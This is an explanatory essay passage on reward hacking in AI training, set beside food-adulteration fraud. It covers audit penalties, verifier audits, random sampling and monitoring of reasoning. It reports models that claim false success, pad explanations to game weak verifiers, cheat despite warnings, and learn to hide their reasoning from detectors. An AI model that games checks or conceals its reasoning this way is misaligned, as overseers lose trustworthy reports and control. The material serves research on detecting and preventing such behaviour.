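A prison sentence can deter food dealers who haven't been caught, because they hear about it. In AI training, the only penalty is a lower score, which changes the model mainly through the answers that receive it.

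A developer can still make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a model earns 1 point for claiming that its answer is correct, nothing for admitting failure, and loses f points when an audit catches a false claim. If the developer audits a share a of the claims, a false claim pays when

(1 − a) × 1 − a × f > 0

or when a is less than 1 ÷ (1 + f). With a penalty of 1 point, the developer has to audit more than half of the claims. With a penalty of 9, slightly over 10 per cent is enough. IBM's researchers ran a game like this and found that when audits were infrequent, models learned to claim success whether or not they had succeeded.

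A developer can set a model's penalty as high as she likes, whereas a court can't take more from a milk dealer than he has. But very large penalties may stop a model from making honest claims that an auditor could mistakenly reject. Liu and colleagues found that heavier penalties only slowed the search for loopholes.

The closest thing to deterrence for an AI model is a warning in its instructions. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero cites, a model cheated in 80 per cent of runs. Asking it not to cheat made no difference, and it cheated in 95 per cent of runs when asked to use only methods the task's designer intended. Warnings worked better in the computer security tests described earlier. On balance, the lack of real punishment makes the problem harder in AI than in food, although courts can still punish the company that sells the model.

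### Auditing a verifier before training

Food laboratories check a new test on samples of known composition. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) audited verifiers in the same way in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, then trained models to see whether the audit had predicted the damage done in training.

The task uses rules that allow or block an action by a software agent. Each case has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, which gives 124,416 possible cases. A program can check all of them to determine exactly which features decided a case. The model has to explain the decision by citing those features.

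The exact score combines precision, the share of the cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the model cited. Suppose three features decided a case. An explanation that cites only those three scores 1. If it cites eight features, including the right three, its recall is still 1 but its precision is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375, and the combined score is

2 × 0.375 × 1 ÷ (0.375 + 1) = 0.55

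A weaker verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. A model can therefore add irrelevant features to its explanation and still get the same full marks as an explanation that cites only the necessary ones.

For the audit, the researchers wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each verifier. They tracked the exact score in every run but let it influence only the runs meant to use it. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731.

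| Verifier used in training | Worse answer scored higher in the audit | True score afterwards (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features enough? | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 13% | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 50% | 0.714 |
| Exact score, 5% random errors in reading features | 4% | 0.821 |
| Exact score, 15% random errors in reading features | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
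| Some features treated as interchangeable | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| AI judge | 9% | 0.865 |

In the first run with the "enough features" check, the verifier's own score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The explanations cited more features as training went on, as the researchers had predicted. The recall-only check produced the same padding.

Checking only the decision was no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad, but training on that check didn't teach the model to pad its answers. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and got the same mark, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Its true score hardly changed, so it ended about 0.16 below the average for the two runs trained on the exact score.

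Arunkumar and colleagues call this kind of shortfall the damage, and estimate it from two quantities:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the error rate from the audit and u is the share of training steps that teach the model something. A short trial run is enough to estimate u. The multiplier β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate answers and 0.77 for those that underrate them. Overrating does more harm because it trains the model towards bad answers, while underrating mostly wastes good ones. With s at 20 per cent and u at 60 per cent, the model would lose 0.22 points with an overrating verifier and 0.09 with an underrating one.

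The researchers fitted this formula after the first set of runs, and they could not reproduce its numbers when they repeated the work with different software and two models. Training against the "enough features" check did harm in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. They tested several explanations for the gap, and none accounted for it. Verifiers that overrate again did more damage for the same error rate, though how much more is very uncertain.

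One of the repeat runs suggests that padding takes some skill. A model that started at 0.672 lost almost nothing, but the same model lost 0.087 when it was better prepared and started at 0.764.

The result for the AI judge is encouraging, but it comes from a single run. The researchers had informally expected the judge to do harm because it overrated the first answers in training. The audit found that the judge ranked answers well and slightly underrated them on average, and it correctly predicted that the judge would not do harm.

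An audit like this is most useful for rejecting a bad verifier early, because it takes few resources and no training. It is less useful for declaring one safe. The researchers prepared padded explanations because they had thought of padding, but an audit would miss a trick nobody had thought of, just as a melamine test misses urea. An audit also requires cases with known answers, which are hard to get for something like helpful advice. For a developer choosing between two imperfect verifiers, Arunkumar and colleagues recommend the one that underrates answers.

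### What training records can't reveal

A developer who skipped the audit might hope to find the errors later in the training records. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that there is no guaranteed way to do this from the records alone. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Two worlds could have the same model, tasks and verifier, but with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. If the verifier gives the same marks in both, training makes the same changes and leaves identical records. A program that reads only those records must reach the same verdict on whether the accepted answers are all correct, so it will be wrong in one of the worlds. For the same reason, no correction based only on the records can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. Similarly, a dairy can't tell which deliveries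 contained melamine from nitrogen readings alone, even if it has ten years of them.

The proof rules out guaranteed success, but a guess can still be right. Someone who knows what a correct answer looks like can read the records and spot some of the errors.

Moya and colleagues also work out when cheating grows. The share of all answers that are correct is p × (1 − q), where p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If training raises p from 50 to 60 per cent while q rises from 30 to 45 per cent, the score improves but correct answers fall from 35 to 33 per cent of the total.

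Training rewards wrong answers that pass, so it pushes the model towards them more strongly when there are more of them. These answers may also share the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones, so that learning to be right also teaches the model to cheat. This second effect can work in the other direction too. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when q started at 10 per cent, rose and then fell when q started at 30 per cent, and fell throughout when q started at 50 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to look for accepted errors before training begins, while they are still rare.

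### Reviewing a random sample

Since the records aren't enough, Moya and colleagues add audits that check whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Training then pushes the model away from the wrong ones. A simple push can also suppress correct answers that resemble them, so the researchers remove the part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. Because that rate stays the same, any drop in accepted wrong answers is matched by an equal rise in accepted correct ones.

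They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The researchers had first trained the model on a mixture of correct, cheating and failing answers.

| Training | Correct answers on new tasks |
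|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| With audits of a random quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

The verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers from the model trained without audits. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, because a random sample can represent the rest. If a developer audits one answer in four, each error she finds counts four times. Auditing a smaller share raises this multiplier and makes the correction less reliable.

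The result is strong evidence for random audits, but not yet for human review. A program did the auditing and made no mistakes, and Moya and colleagues warn that inaccurate audits would weaken the correction. Their proof also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The model had only about half a billion parameters, and the same trick was available on every prompt. Human review would also take a lot of time. If a training run produced 100,000 accepted answers, reviewing a quarter of them at five minutes each would take more than 2,000 hours.

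### Hidden checks, combined checks and corrections

A check that training never uses can reveal a gap that the verifier misses, as the renamed train puzzles did. But it doesn't help if it has the same weakness as the verifier. When Arunkumar and colleagues tried their models on real access rules, the padding model had the highest overall score, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the original model. Its answers still contained irrelevant features, but on those rules, answers that cited nearly everything scored well overall, and only the separate precision score showed the problem.

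Combining checks works best when cheating on one lowers the score on the other. Padding helps with recall but hurts precision. This is why the recall-only verifier ended at 0.692, while the exact score, which adds precision, reached 0.838 and 0.905. Several checks of the same kind protect less well, as with China's three protein methods, which were all based on nitrogen. Moya and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and others in which combining several scoring models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

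Developers can also correct for a verifier's errors mathematically. Moya and colleagues cite a method from Cai and others that adjusts training when the verifier's error rates are known and the errors follow an assumed random pattern. This is like subtracting a known amount of cheating from every reading, and it has the same limit. Once a model has found an exploit, it gives more of the answers that the verifier gets wrong, so an error rate measured beforehand no longer applies.

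The AI remedy called "inoculation prompting" has no sensible counterpart in food. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. In Anthropic's experiment, this removed the wider misbehaviour but not the cheating. Rogero says researchers don't understand well why it works and have found gaps in it. It also doesn't help a user who receives a program written only to pass its tests.

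### Training against a detector

Developers increasingly use a second AI model to read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of cheating. Rogero warns that if developers subtract points for every flag in training, the model can learn to hide its reasoning while continuing to cheat. They may be tempted to do this because the monitoring works well.

Training penalises only the cheating that the detector flags, so it can remove either the cheating or the signs of it. Beekeeping organisations say that when a new marker for syrup is found, syrup makers remove it and sell the same syrup. The problem is worse in AI because the detector is applied at every step of training, and because the model's written reasoning is some of the best evidence a developer has.

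A safer approach is to keep the detector out of the reward and use its flags to find and repair the tests that the model exploited. This makes the model less likely to learn to evade the detector, but a company that discards every flagged version and releases one that was never flagged is still selecting for versions that the detector misses.
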